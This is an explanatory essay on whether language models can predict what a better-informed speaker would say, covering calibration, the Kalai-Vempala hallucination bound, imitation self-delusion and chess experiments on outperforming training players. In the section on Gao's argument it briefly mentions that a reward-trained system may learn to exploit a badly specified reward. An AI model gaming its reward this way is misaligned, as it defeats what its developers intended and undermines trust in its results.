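# Can a language model predict what a more knowledgeable speaker would say?

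## The question, and three ways a speaker can know more than the model

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one by adjusting a neural network until it predicts well how each document in a very large collection (books, news articles, code, forum threads) continues. People wrote most of those documents, and many of the writers knew things that the network does not contain. For example, a chemist who reports a measurement has seen the reading on the instrument, so her text depends on information the model lacks.

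Users ask language models questions that go beyond anything in the training text, and they often ask for the answer an expert would give. Can a model that learned by predicting writers also predict what a more knowledgeable speaker would say, and does a user have reason to believe the result? "Speaker" here means the real or imagined author whose words the model predicts, whether spoken or written.

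### Predicting a text and predicting its author

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, called the context, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, writes the probability of token xᵢ given all the tokens before it as p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). Multiplying these probabilities along a document gives the probability of the whole document. Kalai and Vempala (2024) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that the same model can therefore predict the next word of an existing text or produce a new text, by repeatedly drawing a token from its own probabilities and adding it to the context.

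A prompt conditions the model, which means it restricts the model's predictions to texts that begin with, or fit, what the user has supplied. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a predictive model as a distribution over observations of the world given some condition. On this view, a prompt is evidence about what kind of document is being written and who is writing it.

Andreas gives an example with a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The prompt describes a person, Pat, who watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt says that Pat is a physicist, the model has Pat predict that both will fall at the same rate. When the prompt instead says that Pat has never seen the demonstration, the model has Pat predict that the ball will land first, and the narration then corrects the mistake.

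An author's knowledge is what statisticians call a latent variable, something that shapes the data (here, the author's text) without appearing in it. In Andreas's account of where training text comes from, people with various beliefs and desires form an intention to communicate something and then produce an utterance. The training data contains only the utterances. But an author's beliefs make some continuations more likely than others, so a model that infers those beliefs from the context will predict the text better than one that does not.

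Suppose that chemists write a quarter of the replies to a forum question about a solvent, and that they state the right boiling point 95% of the time, while other people get it right 35% of the time. If the author of a reply is unknown, the model should give the right value a probability of 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.35, or 50%. Averaging over the possible authors in this way, with each weighted by probability, is called marginalising. If the reply opens with a phrase that raises the chance of a chemist to 90%, the same calculation gives 89%. The probability rises because the model has more evidence about the author, not because it has learned more chemistry.

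Andreas also tested the idea in a toy world. He generated 10,000 short documents, each by a single author who believed one set of propositions, a different set, or everything in both. He then trained a small network on the documents without labeling the authors. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. Real authors do not recite lists of propositions, and Andreas says that real models do not infer an author's state so cleanly.

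### Base models and assistants

A base model is a network that has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. Developers can then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers or rewards. A base model can also serve as a rough assistant without post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, so that the most likely continuation was another helpful reply. This method only conditions the network's predictions on the added text, while post-training changes the network's parameters.

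How much of the predictor survives post-training is an open question. Marks and his co-authors propose that most of it does. In their account, the network still predicts a character, called "the Assistant", and post-training refines which character that is. They compare the assistant's errors to those of a character in a story who says that water boils at 50 °C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. They attribute common mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word, to limits of the network itself. No character can be more competent than the network allows, on this account, though they are unsure how complete it is.

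Other measurements show that models predict less faithfully after post-training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured the distance between the frequencies a prompt specified and those in the model's output, where 0 is a perfect match. It tested OLMo-2, a model family whose whole training pipeline is public. The base model was already an unreliable sampler, with a distance of 0.236, and the distance grew at each of three post-training stages, to 0.442.

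The assistants people use in 2026 are no longer pure predictors, because they have gone through post-training, much of it with rewards. Arguments about prediction therefore apply directly to base models but only partly to assistants.

### Stored, derivable and unavailable knowledge

Suppose that a colleague asks a chemist for three numbers, and a model has to predict her replies.

- **The boiling point of ethanol.** It is about 78 °C at normal pressure, and any textbook has it. This is stored knowledge, already in the model.
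- **The heat that a certain reaction releases.** No table lists this reaction, but tables do list the heats of formation of the substances involved, and the answer follows by adding and subtracting them. This is derivable knowledge, which the model can obtain by combining or reasoning from what is in it.
- **The melting point of a new compound.** The chemist made it last week, measured it yesterday and has told nobody. This is unavailable knowledge. Data on similar compounds may narrow the range, but the value itself is neither in the model nor deducible from what is.

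The borders between these three ways depend on the model. A fact can appear in the training text without being stored in a usable way, because a network learns best what recurs. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) calculate that, in a simplified case, a base model should state false birthdays at least 20% of the time if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear there exactly once. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. A melting point from the appendix of one old thesis is more like a birthday that appears once.

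A larger model can also store facts that a smaller one lacks. The Kempner Institute's *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* compares two versions of LLaMA, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on a Wikipedia passage about the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The two models' uncertainty differed most on factual words, such as the name of his advisor.

When knowledge can be derived, the limit is how much work the model does to derive it. Kalai and Vempala separate arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, from systematic ones, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523. They find no statistical reason for models to get the systematic kind wrong, but models still do. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", a question that contains all the information needed to answer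 it. In ten trials the model answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and answered 1.

A speaker can be ahead of the model by reasoning better from the same facts. The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* makes this point about systems that learn by imitating people. Suppose a person and an imitator have the same information, and each can use a calculator at a small penalty. If the person is good at mental arithmetic and the imitator is bad at it, the imitator will copy the person's habit of doing without the calculator and so use it too rarely.

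A model can get the chemist's reaction heat wrong in the same way. She does the sum on scrap paper and writes down only the result, so a model continuing her note has to produce the number without the working. A user can fix this by asking for the steps or providing a calculator. But whether an answer is derivable always depends on how much computation is available. Kalai, Nachum and their co-authors mention encrypted messages, where the question may determine the reply, but no feasible computation can find it.

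Neither remedy produces yesterday's melting point. For that, somebody has to ask the chemist.

### A good prediction and a trustworthy answer

Suppose published data on related compounds narrow a compound's melting point to ten whole-degree values, from 141 to 150 °C, and favour none of them. The model gives each value a probability of 10%. Has it succeeded in predicting what a more knowledgeable speaker would say?

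The model's probabilities are right as predictions. The usual test is calibration, the match between stated probability and frequency. Kalai and Vempala explain it with a weather forecaster: it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Over 1,000 questions like the one about the melting point, the model would give a 10% probability to 10,000 values, and 1,000 of them would match the chemist's answers. The model would be perfectly calibrated, because that is one in ten.

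When the model writes the reply, it draws one of the ten values and produces, say, "It melts at 146 °C." This will be right one time in ten, so about 900 of 1,000 replies will be false. A low sampling temperature, which makes the model almost always choose its most probable continuation, does not help, because no value is more probable than the others. A trustworthy answer would be the value the chemist would actually give, but a user cannot tell which value that is from a calibrated distribution over what she might say.

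The training objective does not close this gap. During pre-training, the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the value is a single token, the even spread over ten values has an average penalty of 2.30. A model that gave 91% to one value and 1% to each of the others would average 4.15, because it would usually favour the wrong value. So training pushes the model towards the even spread, which is right if the aim is prediction. Kalai and Vempala note that prediction and generation have different requirements. A phone keyboard is useful if it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model that uses the same probabilities to make up sentences about who had a tuna sandwich, where and why, will produce mostly falsehoods.

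Real systems can behave much like the example with ten values. Kalai, Nachum and their co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. DeepSeek-V3 is an assistant, so the case does not isolate what prediction alone would do, but three different wrong dates are what one would expect if the model were drawing on a wide spread of dates.

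There is good evidence that a model can be well calibrated without knowing much. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers per question from each model, grouped the answers that meant the same, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. A calibrated model should be right on 70% of the questions where this share is 70%. In more than 650 evaluations on trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even some with under a billion parameters, while reward-based post-training often made models miscalibrated. Among those base models, calibration error showed no correlation with accuracy, so a weak model can be wrong far more often than a strong one and be just as well calibrated.

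Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. If a model put 70% on answers that were right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from them would lower its training penalty, and training should make improvements this easy. The explanation requires the network to predict the spread of its own answers before it begins to write, but not to identify the correct one.

Calibrated predictions can therefore be of little use. Kalai and Vempala observe that a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but this forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A predicted probability also doesn't show why the model is uncertain. A model might give ten outcomes 10% each because the speaker is about to roll a ten-sided die, in which case there is nothing more to know, or because the speaker has a definite value that the model lacks.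 *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) addresses this difference and warns that missing information can lead even a well-trained model to make up incorrect content.

If a model lacks the value of the melting point, a trustworthy reply would be "I don't know" or a range. The chemist would write the number, since she has it in her notebook. Kalai, Nachum and their co-authors conclude more generally in their 2026 paper that a model that avoids made-up facts should be poorly calibrated as a predictor of text, because it has to decline where the writers it learned from stated a value.

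## Theory: imitating a speaker who has information the model lacks

A chemist writes "It melts at 146 °C" because she has read the instrument. A model that continues her note does not have her reading, but it learned from notes by people who had taken readings and so seldom wrote that they did not know.

### Guessing what the speaker knew

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, described the consequences of this in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behaviour cloning trains a system to give the highest possible probability to what human experts did in recorded examples. Gao counts prompting a model like GPT-3 as behaviour cloning, because the training text is a record of what people wrote.

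Let x be the text that the speaker writes, and h the information that she has and the model lacks. The model's probability for x is

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h).

This is marginalising again, this time over what an author may have seen. Drawing a text from P(x) is equivalent to first drawing h from P(h) and then drawing a text from P(x | h). For the melting point, P(h) gives each of ten values 10%, and P(x | h) puts nearly all its weight on stating the value without hedging. So the model's output is what one would get by picking one of the ten readings at random and giving it to the chemist to write up.

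The network need not go through these two steps internally. The equivalence applies only to its output, which is as confident as that of someone who has seen the information. Gao gives the example of a person who has more common sense than the model and therefore asks fewer questions about everyday matters than the model should. Similarly, suppose a doctor with a patient's chart open answers 100 queries about the patient and asks for more information in three of them. A perfect imitator without the chart will also ask in about three, although it should ask nearly every time, and will answer the rest as if it had read the chart.

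Gao calls this miscalibration, while Nakkiran and colleagues found that most base models are well calibrated. Both can be true because the finished sentence does not show the user the calibrated probabilities.

A model makes the opposite error when it has more information than the person it imitates. It collects information it does not need and then does not use it, so its decision is as poor as the person's. Gao considers this error less dangerous, though it can lead people to underestimate a system's knowledge. A model imitating a country doctor could make both errors, because it may lack the patient's chart but contain more pharmacology than she learned.

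The hidden information can also be a result the speaker worked out, like the reaction heat the chemist calculated on scrap paper. Gao calls the model's ignorance of such a result logical uncertainty. His calculator example also covers the opposite case, where an imitator that is better at arithmetic than the person uses the calculator too often.

In principle, a user can prevent all this by putting everything the speaker knew into the prompt. Gao doubts that this works in practice, because so much in an ordinary exchange is implicit that people will leave something out. He adds that the reply won't show that anything is missing. If the user forgets to mention that the patient has weak kidneys, the model will still write a dose, and the reply will look the same as one that took the kidneys into account.

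Arbital's *Against mimicry* treats the gap as a smaller problem. It considers a system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. The essay finds this approach seriously flawed, but it lists the user's extra information among the less serious problems, because handling it is part of the prediction problem. That is correct for prediction, where the sum over h accounts for the information the model lacks. Gao's objection concerns the next step, when the system acts on one sample from that sum.

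Gao also expects the problem to persist in much more capable imitators, because the training objective stays the same. Training by reward changes the objective, since an agent that is too confident or too timid gets less reward. But he worries that a system trained this way may learn to exploit a badly specified reward.

### The prize-or-frog problem

Once the model has written "146 °C", the number is part of the context for its next sentence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) uses a game with two boxes to show why that matters. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows which box holds the prize and opens it. A model learns from records of many such games, which show the box she opened and what she found in it, but not what she knew beforehand.

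Write Θ for the box that holds the prize and A for the box that the player opens. Let the model watch at first. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of ½, since

P(A = 1) = P(A = 1 | Θ = 1) P(Θ = 1) + P(A = 1 | Θ = 2) P(Θ = 2) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

Suppose she opens box 1. By Bayes' rule,

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1,

so the model predicts a prize with probability 1. It is right, because she opens box 1 only when the prize is there.

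When the model plays in her place, it draws a box from its own prediction, so it opens each box half of the time. It then predicts the contents with the same formula, which ignores who made the choice, so it again predicts a prize with probability 1, whichever box it opened. The prize is there only half of the time, so over 1,000 games the model would predict 1,000 prizes and find about 500. The model is using its own action as evidence about the world, an error that Ortega and his co-authors call a self-delusion.

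Their remedy is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention, which means a value that someone sets from outside, without regard to Θ. Causal statistics writes this as do(A = 1). The choice then has some probability q that is the same wherever the prize is, and q cancels:

P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½.

The choice gives no information about the position of the prize. Averaging over the two positions gives the chance of finding it:

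P(prize | do(A = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

| Who opens box 1 | Model's probability that the prize is in box 1 | Predicted chance of a prize | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The model, using its choice as evidence | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| The model, treating its choice as an intervention | ½ | ½ | ½ |

### What the correction requires, and when it is unnecessary

Using the do-operator requires knowing what causes what. Ortega and colleagues point out that the answer changes if the choice comes first and determines where the prize goes, as when a host waits for the player to choose and then puts the prize in that box. The records look the same as before, with half showing box 1 and a prize and half showing box 2 and a prize. But in this game the model is right to predict a prize with certainty. The same data therefore fit two games, one in which the correct prediction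 is ½ and one in which it is 1. More records would not show which game is being played, so the model needs some assumption about the causes.

In a longer game, the error can reinforce itself. Ortega and his co-authors simulated a row of five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that does not know which machine is best starts by giving each a 20% chance. Suppose it picks machine 3 and wins nothing. With these figures, the loss alone should lower the probability that machine 3 is the best from 20% to about 8%. If the imitator also counts its own pick as an expert's pick, the probability rises to 33%. In one simulated run, an imitator that made this mistake chose a poor machine in nineteen of twenty rounds, although that machine paid out only five times. When the imitator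 treated its picks as interventions, all three runs ended mostly on the best machine.

Guessing the hidden variable is not itself a mistake in these games. Gao's two-step procedure, which draws a value for the variable and then acts as an expert who knew that value would act, is a respectable strategy that statisticians call Thompson sampling. It works because the player sees whether the machines pay and learns from the results. A model that answers one question about a melting point gets no such feedback unless the user objects.

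The argument carries over to text. If a user writes the first and third words of a sequence and the model writes the second, the second word is not evidence of what the user knows or intends. But a model that only predicts text gives the fourth word the same probability no matter who wrote the second. Ortega and his co-authors add that if a model's output ends up in a later training set, training on it will confirm the model's errors.

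The delusion does not arise when the context reveals the hidden variable Θ. If a label shows the model which box has the prize, the model opens that box and correctly predicts the prize. Using the choice as evidence and treating it as an intervention then give the same answer. A partial clue reduces the difference between predicted and actual success. If the label is right 95% of the time and the model draws its choice from its own prediction, it will find the prize in 90.5% of games while predicting it in all of them. The delusion also does not arise if the expert's choices depended on nothing hidden. Ortega and his co-authors think that many practical domains could escape serious harm for such reasons.

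### A trader who always profits

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to an expert trader. She can tell from intuition or private data whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and she buys or sells accordingly. In the records of her trades, every purchase and every sale therefore makes a profit. If rises and falls are equally common, a model that learns from these records assigns a 50% probability each to buying and selling. It predicts a profit with certainty whichever it does, but it loses money half of the time.

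Asking this model how its trade will turn out would not help a user, because it makes the same prediction for good trades and bad ones. Its training data contains no losing trades, since the trader's private knowledge kept her from making any. Douglas and his co-authors stress that the model predicts this data without fault, so neither a larger network nor more data of the same kind would remove the problem.

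Douglas and his co-authors give the example of a language model answering a question about a research paper. The model is unsure who wrote the paper and writes "Maxwell". The name is now in the context, where it looks like it was written by someone who had the paper at hand. The model then builds on the guess as if Maxwell were the author. This would explain why a model sometimes elaborates on an error instead of correcting it, but the example is an illustration that they did not test.

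One experiment tested a small network on a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the last five had a new one each time. The experts in the training games always knew the whole code, but the network could learn only the ten fixed settings and had to guess the other five. It opened the lock in about 16% of games. The gap between its predictions of success and the true chances was 1.39 on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. Being certain of an event that happens one time in four would give about the same figure.

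One remedy, proposed by Ortega and his co-authors, is to have the model make its own choice during training and then have an expert reveal what she would have done. The expert must be present and know the hidden variable. In 2021 they described doing the same from recordings alone as an open problem. Douglas and colleagues show that feedback can replace the expert. If the model trades on its own and somebody records the results, half of its purchases will lose money, and a model that learns from those records will predict a profit with probability ½. In the padlock game, this kind of retraining taught the model that it did not know the code, without teaching it the code, and cut the gap to about an eighth.

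### How often a calibrated model must state falsehoods

None of these arguments gives a general rate for false statements. Kalai and Vempala proved a lower bound on the rate of hallucination, the usual name for plausible falsehoods from a language model. Their proof concerns a simplified world with these assumptions:

- The world does not change, and the training data are n documents, each an independent draw from the same distribution.
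- Each document contains at most one "factoid", an arbitrary, plausible piece of information that may be true or false. The training documents contain only true ones, which count as facts.
- False factoids outnumber facts by a factor of at least eˢ.
- Given the training data, all factoids that do not appear there are equally likely to be true, and all have the same expected frequency in text.
- The model writes without a prompt.

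Then for any learning algorithm, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the possible worlds and training sets,

H ≥ M − C − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n).

H is the probability that a text from the model contains a false factoid. M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n. C is the model's miscalibration, on a scale from 0 to 1. To compute C, one groups the factoids by the probability the model gives them and spreads the true frequency of each group evenly over its members. C is the largest difference, for any set of factoids, between the set's probability under this evened-out distribution and its probability under the model.

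For example, a million documents might describe who ate what for lunch and where, with half of them reporting a lunch that no other document mentions. If there are a million false reports for every true one and δ is 1%, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.0062. At least 49% of what a perfectly calibrated model writes will then contain a falsehood.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training data can be used to estimate how much is missing from it, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If half of the reports in a large sample appear only once, then about half of any further reports will be new. A calibrated model therefore has to give about half of its probability to new reports. It has no way to distinguish the true ones, and nearly all of the possible ones are false, so nearly all of the new reports it writes will be false too. The model won't necessarily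 get the facts that appeared once wrong, since it could memorise all of them.

Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound cannot be much higher. A program that repeats a known report half the time and makes up a new one at random the other half is close to calibrated and is wrong at most half the time.

The bound covers only arbitrary facts, not systematic ones that a model can derive. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication date of *The Shining* as an example of an arbitrary fact. Real facts are often somewhere between arbitrary and systematic. If many people eat the same lunch in the same place every day, some unseen reports are much more likely than others, and a model that learns these habits may make fewer errors.

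The result is also weaker under weaker assumptions. Kalai and Vempala give a version that drops the condition on frequencies and requires only that no unseen factoid is much more likely to be true than the average one. This version is useful only if falsehoods outnumber facts by much more than the number of training documents. *Innovation* (2026) similarly notes that one form of the bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) treated the inequality as an equation and looked for exact weights for facts seen once and for miscalibration. The weights varied so much with the model and the data that the paper keeps only the qualitative relationship. The formula is therefore poorly suited to calculating the error rate of a particular product.

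Kalai and Vempala's bound on hallucination applies to models that stay calibrated, and to arbitrary facts that often appear only once in the training text. It does not show that hallucination is inevitable, as they say themselves. Citations of books and articles are arbitrary, but most of them appear many times, so the bound for them is low. Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references, which have caused much of the public trouble, must have some other cause, such as a network with too little capacity to store all the real ones.

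### Assistants that can search or decline

Gao's formula is an identity, so it holds for any exact predictor. His conclusion also requires that the hidden information stays hidden, but a model can find it by searching. If an assistant opens the patient's chart, nearly all the probability in P(h) is then concentrated on what the chart contains, so guessing h does little harm.

But the assistant first has to start the search. If it learned when to search by imitating experts, it will search as rarely as they did, as with the calculator. Training has to teach the assistant to search when it lacks information, and imitating experts does not teach that. Searching also can't find information that was never shared, such as the melting point that the chemist has told nobody.

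In Ortega and his co-authors' terms, a search query is the model's own action, while the result is an observation because it comes from outside the model. The model may properly use the result as evidence. If an assistant guesses that Maxwell wrote the paper and searches for his publications, the results show that Maxwell exists and has published. They are evidence that he wrote this paper only if it is among them, even if they seem to support the guess.

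Search also weakens the Kalai-Vempala bound. Kalai and Vempala note that a model need not make up facts that are already in the prompt, and they see their result as a reason to let models consult a database of facts while writing, even one built only from the training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues write that their later analysis covers models that search. Their general inequality does apply to any system that assigns probabilities to responses. However, their theorem about arbitrary facts assumes that the answer to a question missing from the training data is random as far as the system can tell, which is false whenever a search finds the answer.

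A base model can write "I don't know", but it does so about as often as the writers it learned from. The theorem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* covers questions and counts "I don't know" as a valid answer, but this barely lowers the minimum error rate. For a calibrated model with a billion training examples, the 20% minimum for birthdays falls only to about 19%.

An assistant can avoid false statements by declining when it lacks the answer, whatever the original writers would have done. Kalai and his co-authors describe a system that has a table of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text, as the bound requires. In the lunch example, a model that recites known reports half of the time and declines the other half would state nothing false, and its miscalibration C would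 have to be at least 0.49. Post-training can make an assistant more likely to decline, although most tests developers use to compare models give no credit for declining.

Declining also prevents the self-delusion in the box game, because a model that opens no box has no choice of its own to mistake for an informed one. A guess labeled as a guess should also be safer than a flat statement. People who write "I'm only guessing, but perhaps Maxwell" usually don't have the paper in front of them, so a model that has written those words should be less likely to continue as if their author had the paper.

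## Theory and chess experiments: how a predictor can outperform the people it learned from

A model that imitates one better-informed writer will often do worse than that writer. But many questions don't depend on one person's private information, and the training text comes from millions of people. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, describes systems that learn by imitation as not generally intended to outperform the expert they learn from. A language model might still outperform the people it learns from, because predicting a text can take more skill than writing it, and because the model can combine what many people know.

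### Predicting what the writer only had to observe

The page *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a medical example. A doctor's report describes a patient who became confused and began to tremble on the third day in hospital, and then gives the level of ammonia in the blood. The doctor only has to copy down the laboratory result, but a model in training has to predict the word before seeing it. Suppose the model gives 70% to "elevated", 20% to "normal" and 10% to other words, and the report continues with "normal". Training then adjusts the parameters slightly, so that whatever in the network favoured "normal" has a little more influence next time. Over many reports, this rewards a network for modelling illness as well as the style of medical reports.

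Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gives a starker example in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He imagines a web page on which each line shows the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The list's author could pick 101 and 103 and multiply them to get 10,403. A model reading from left to right sees 10,403 first and has to factor it to predict the rest of the line, which is much harder than multiplying when the primes are large. Yudkowsky also points out that an actress can know a person well enough to predict his errors and play him convincingly without being as error-prone as he is.

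This argument is about the training target. Training continues to reward improvement after a model becomes as good as the people who wrote the text, because the penalty for wrong predictions can still fall. Yudkowsky also wrote that the training task is harder than being a human. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that this comparison is confused, because brains also predict sensory input and could always predict it better. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to rebut the idea that imitating human text cannot make a system smarter than the text.

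His narrower claim is correct, but it leaves open how good real networks will become. Another commenter saw no reason to think that existing architectures, of realistic size and trained on a realistic amount of data, could ever predict so well. The page with the medical example also leaves open whether language models will learn enough to automate science. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* takes its title from the difference between a system's training task and what the system is.

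Part of the target is also impossible for any network to predict, because patients with identical records can have different ammonia levels. Medical skill can help a model infer everything the record supports, but the rest of the doctor's advantage comes from information the record doesn't contain. The list of primes is different, because the product determines the answer and the model lacks only the computation to find it.

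Language models were already better than people at predicting text when researchers generally considered them worse at answering questions and writing code. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token of web pages. The participants made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant, and the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each did no better than the rest.

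Some of this gap came from the unfamiliar units, since it shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that the models may have won because they store more general knowledge than a person, and that they could still be poor at planning. Predicting text well is therefore weak evidence that a model can answer a question that the writers of its training text could not.

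### What it means to beat the writers

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, derives five mechanisms that can let an imitator outperform the people it imitates: noise, specialisation, interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge. He also distinguishes four grades of "superhuman", because a model can beat people in general without beating the best person on any question.

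Each grade compares the model's average squared error with a different human benchmark. For example, suppose three chemists estimate the melting points of two compounds that both melt at 100 °C. The first chemist estimates 100 and 130, the second 130 and 100, and the third 90 and 90.

| Grade | The model's error must be no larger than | Squared error to match in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average of the individual errors | 333 |
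| Medium | the error of the averaged answers | 44 |
| Strong | the error of the best single person | 100 |
| Super-strong | the error of the best answer to each question, whoever gave it | 0 |

In this example the medium grade is harder to reach than the strong one, because the average of the three estimates, about 107, is closer to the truth than the third chemist's 90. Cunningham notes that in other cases the strong grade can be harder. He thinks an imitator can easily reach the weak, medium and strong grades by reducing noise and combining expertise. The super-strong grade would require interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge.

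### Why ordinary sampling cannot beat the best expert, and low temperature can

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give a mathematical treatment of noise. They consider k experts, where expert i answers question x with answer y with probability fᵢ(y | x). Each answer earns a reward, and R(f) is the average reward of someone who answers according to f. A model transcends its experts if

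R(model) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ),

which means that it earns more on average than the best of them. This is close to Cunningham's strong grade.

Their basic result assumes that all the experts face the same mix of questions, that an expert picked at random answers each one, and that the model has unlimited data and fits it perfectly. The model then learns the average of the experts' probabilities, f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x). Since the average reward is linear in these probabilities,

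R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ).

Drawing an answer from f̄ is the same as picking an expert at random and letting her answer. A model that does this performs exactly as well as the average expert, so it cannot beat the best one.

Lowering the temperature changes this. In the usual implementation, the model raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as τ approaches 0 the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1. Suppose two chess players each find the right move 40% of the time. The rest of the time, one always plays wrong move A and the other always plays wrong move B. Averaging their probabilities gives 40% for the right move and 30% for each wrong one. A model that samples from this average at τ = 1 will be right 40% of the time, like the players. At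 τ = 0.5 it will be right 47% of the time, and at τ = 0.1 about 90%.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if always choosing the most probable answer beats the best expert, then so does sampling at any low enough temperature. They describe low temperature as a majority vote among the experts, but a move only needs more votes than any other, and the right move in this example wins with 40%. The same effect can occur with a single expert. If a player usually finds the best move but sometimes plays at random, her errors are spread over many moves, and a model that always picks her most common move will play better than she does.

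### One speaker in a hundred

The correct answer can win such a vote even when very few speakers know it. Suppose one speaker in 100 knows the answer to a question, and the other 99 guess evenly among 100 options. The correct answer gets 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01, or 1.99%, and every other option gets 0.99%. A model that samples from these probabilities will be right about one time in fifty, while one that chooses the most probable answer will always be right.

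On this question, the model does only as well as the speaker who knows the answer. But suppose there are 100 such questions, and each speaker knows the answer to a different one. Each speaker then gets 1.99% of them right on average, while the model that chooses the most probable answer gets all 100 right. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which each expert always answers some questions correctly and guesses at random on the rest.

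The model needs a lot of data to identify the most common answer. In 4,000 replies, the correct answer would appear about 80 times and each wrong answer about 40 times, so the correct answer would nearly always be the most common. In 100 replies, the correct answer would appear about twice, and some wrong answer would usually appear four or more times by chance.

The vote also depends on the errors being independent. If three of the 99 guessers give the same wrong answer because they share a misconception, that answer gets a probability of 0.03 + 0.96 × 0.01, or 3.96%, while the true answer gets 1.96%. The most probable answer is then wrong, and at a low temperature the model gives it every time. Two people sharing a misconception would have been enough. A user can't detect the error from the probabilities, since the false answer is about twice as probable as the true one was when nobody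 shared a misconception.

When nobody who wrote the training text knows the answer, as with the chemist's new compound, the vote cannot produce it. If an old error about similar compounds is widespread, the vote will favour that error.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess, where ratings measure skill. They used about a billion games that people played on Lichess, a free chess site, between January and October 2023. They trained networks with 50 million parameters, called ChessFormers, to predict the text of these games. They trained each network only on games by players rated below a limit of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500.

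The networks received only the written moves and the result of each game, not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To play, a network continued the text of the current game, and it lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. Each network played 100 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at each of three levels.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 reached ratings of about 1,500, well above those of the players whose games they had learned from. As the theory predicts, they did not exceed their limits at ordinary temperature. The network with a limit of 1,500 did not exceed its limit at any temperature.

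To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to evaluate the moves in 100 games by the network with the 1,000 limit. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the network's estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 39.95% on average, and the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. The gain was uneven, with large improvements in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

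Zhang and colleagues think the third network failed because its training data was less diverse. In positions that occurred often enough to compare players' moves, they found that the moves varied less as the rating limit rose. In their view, a player rated 1,000 may be like a player rated 1,500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1,500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2,000. If stronger players tend to make the same mistakes, a vote will keep those mistakes.

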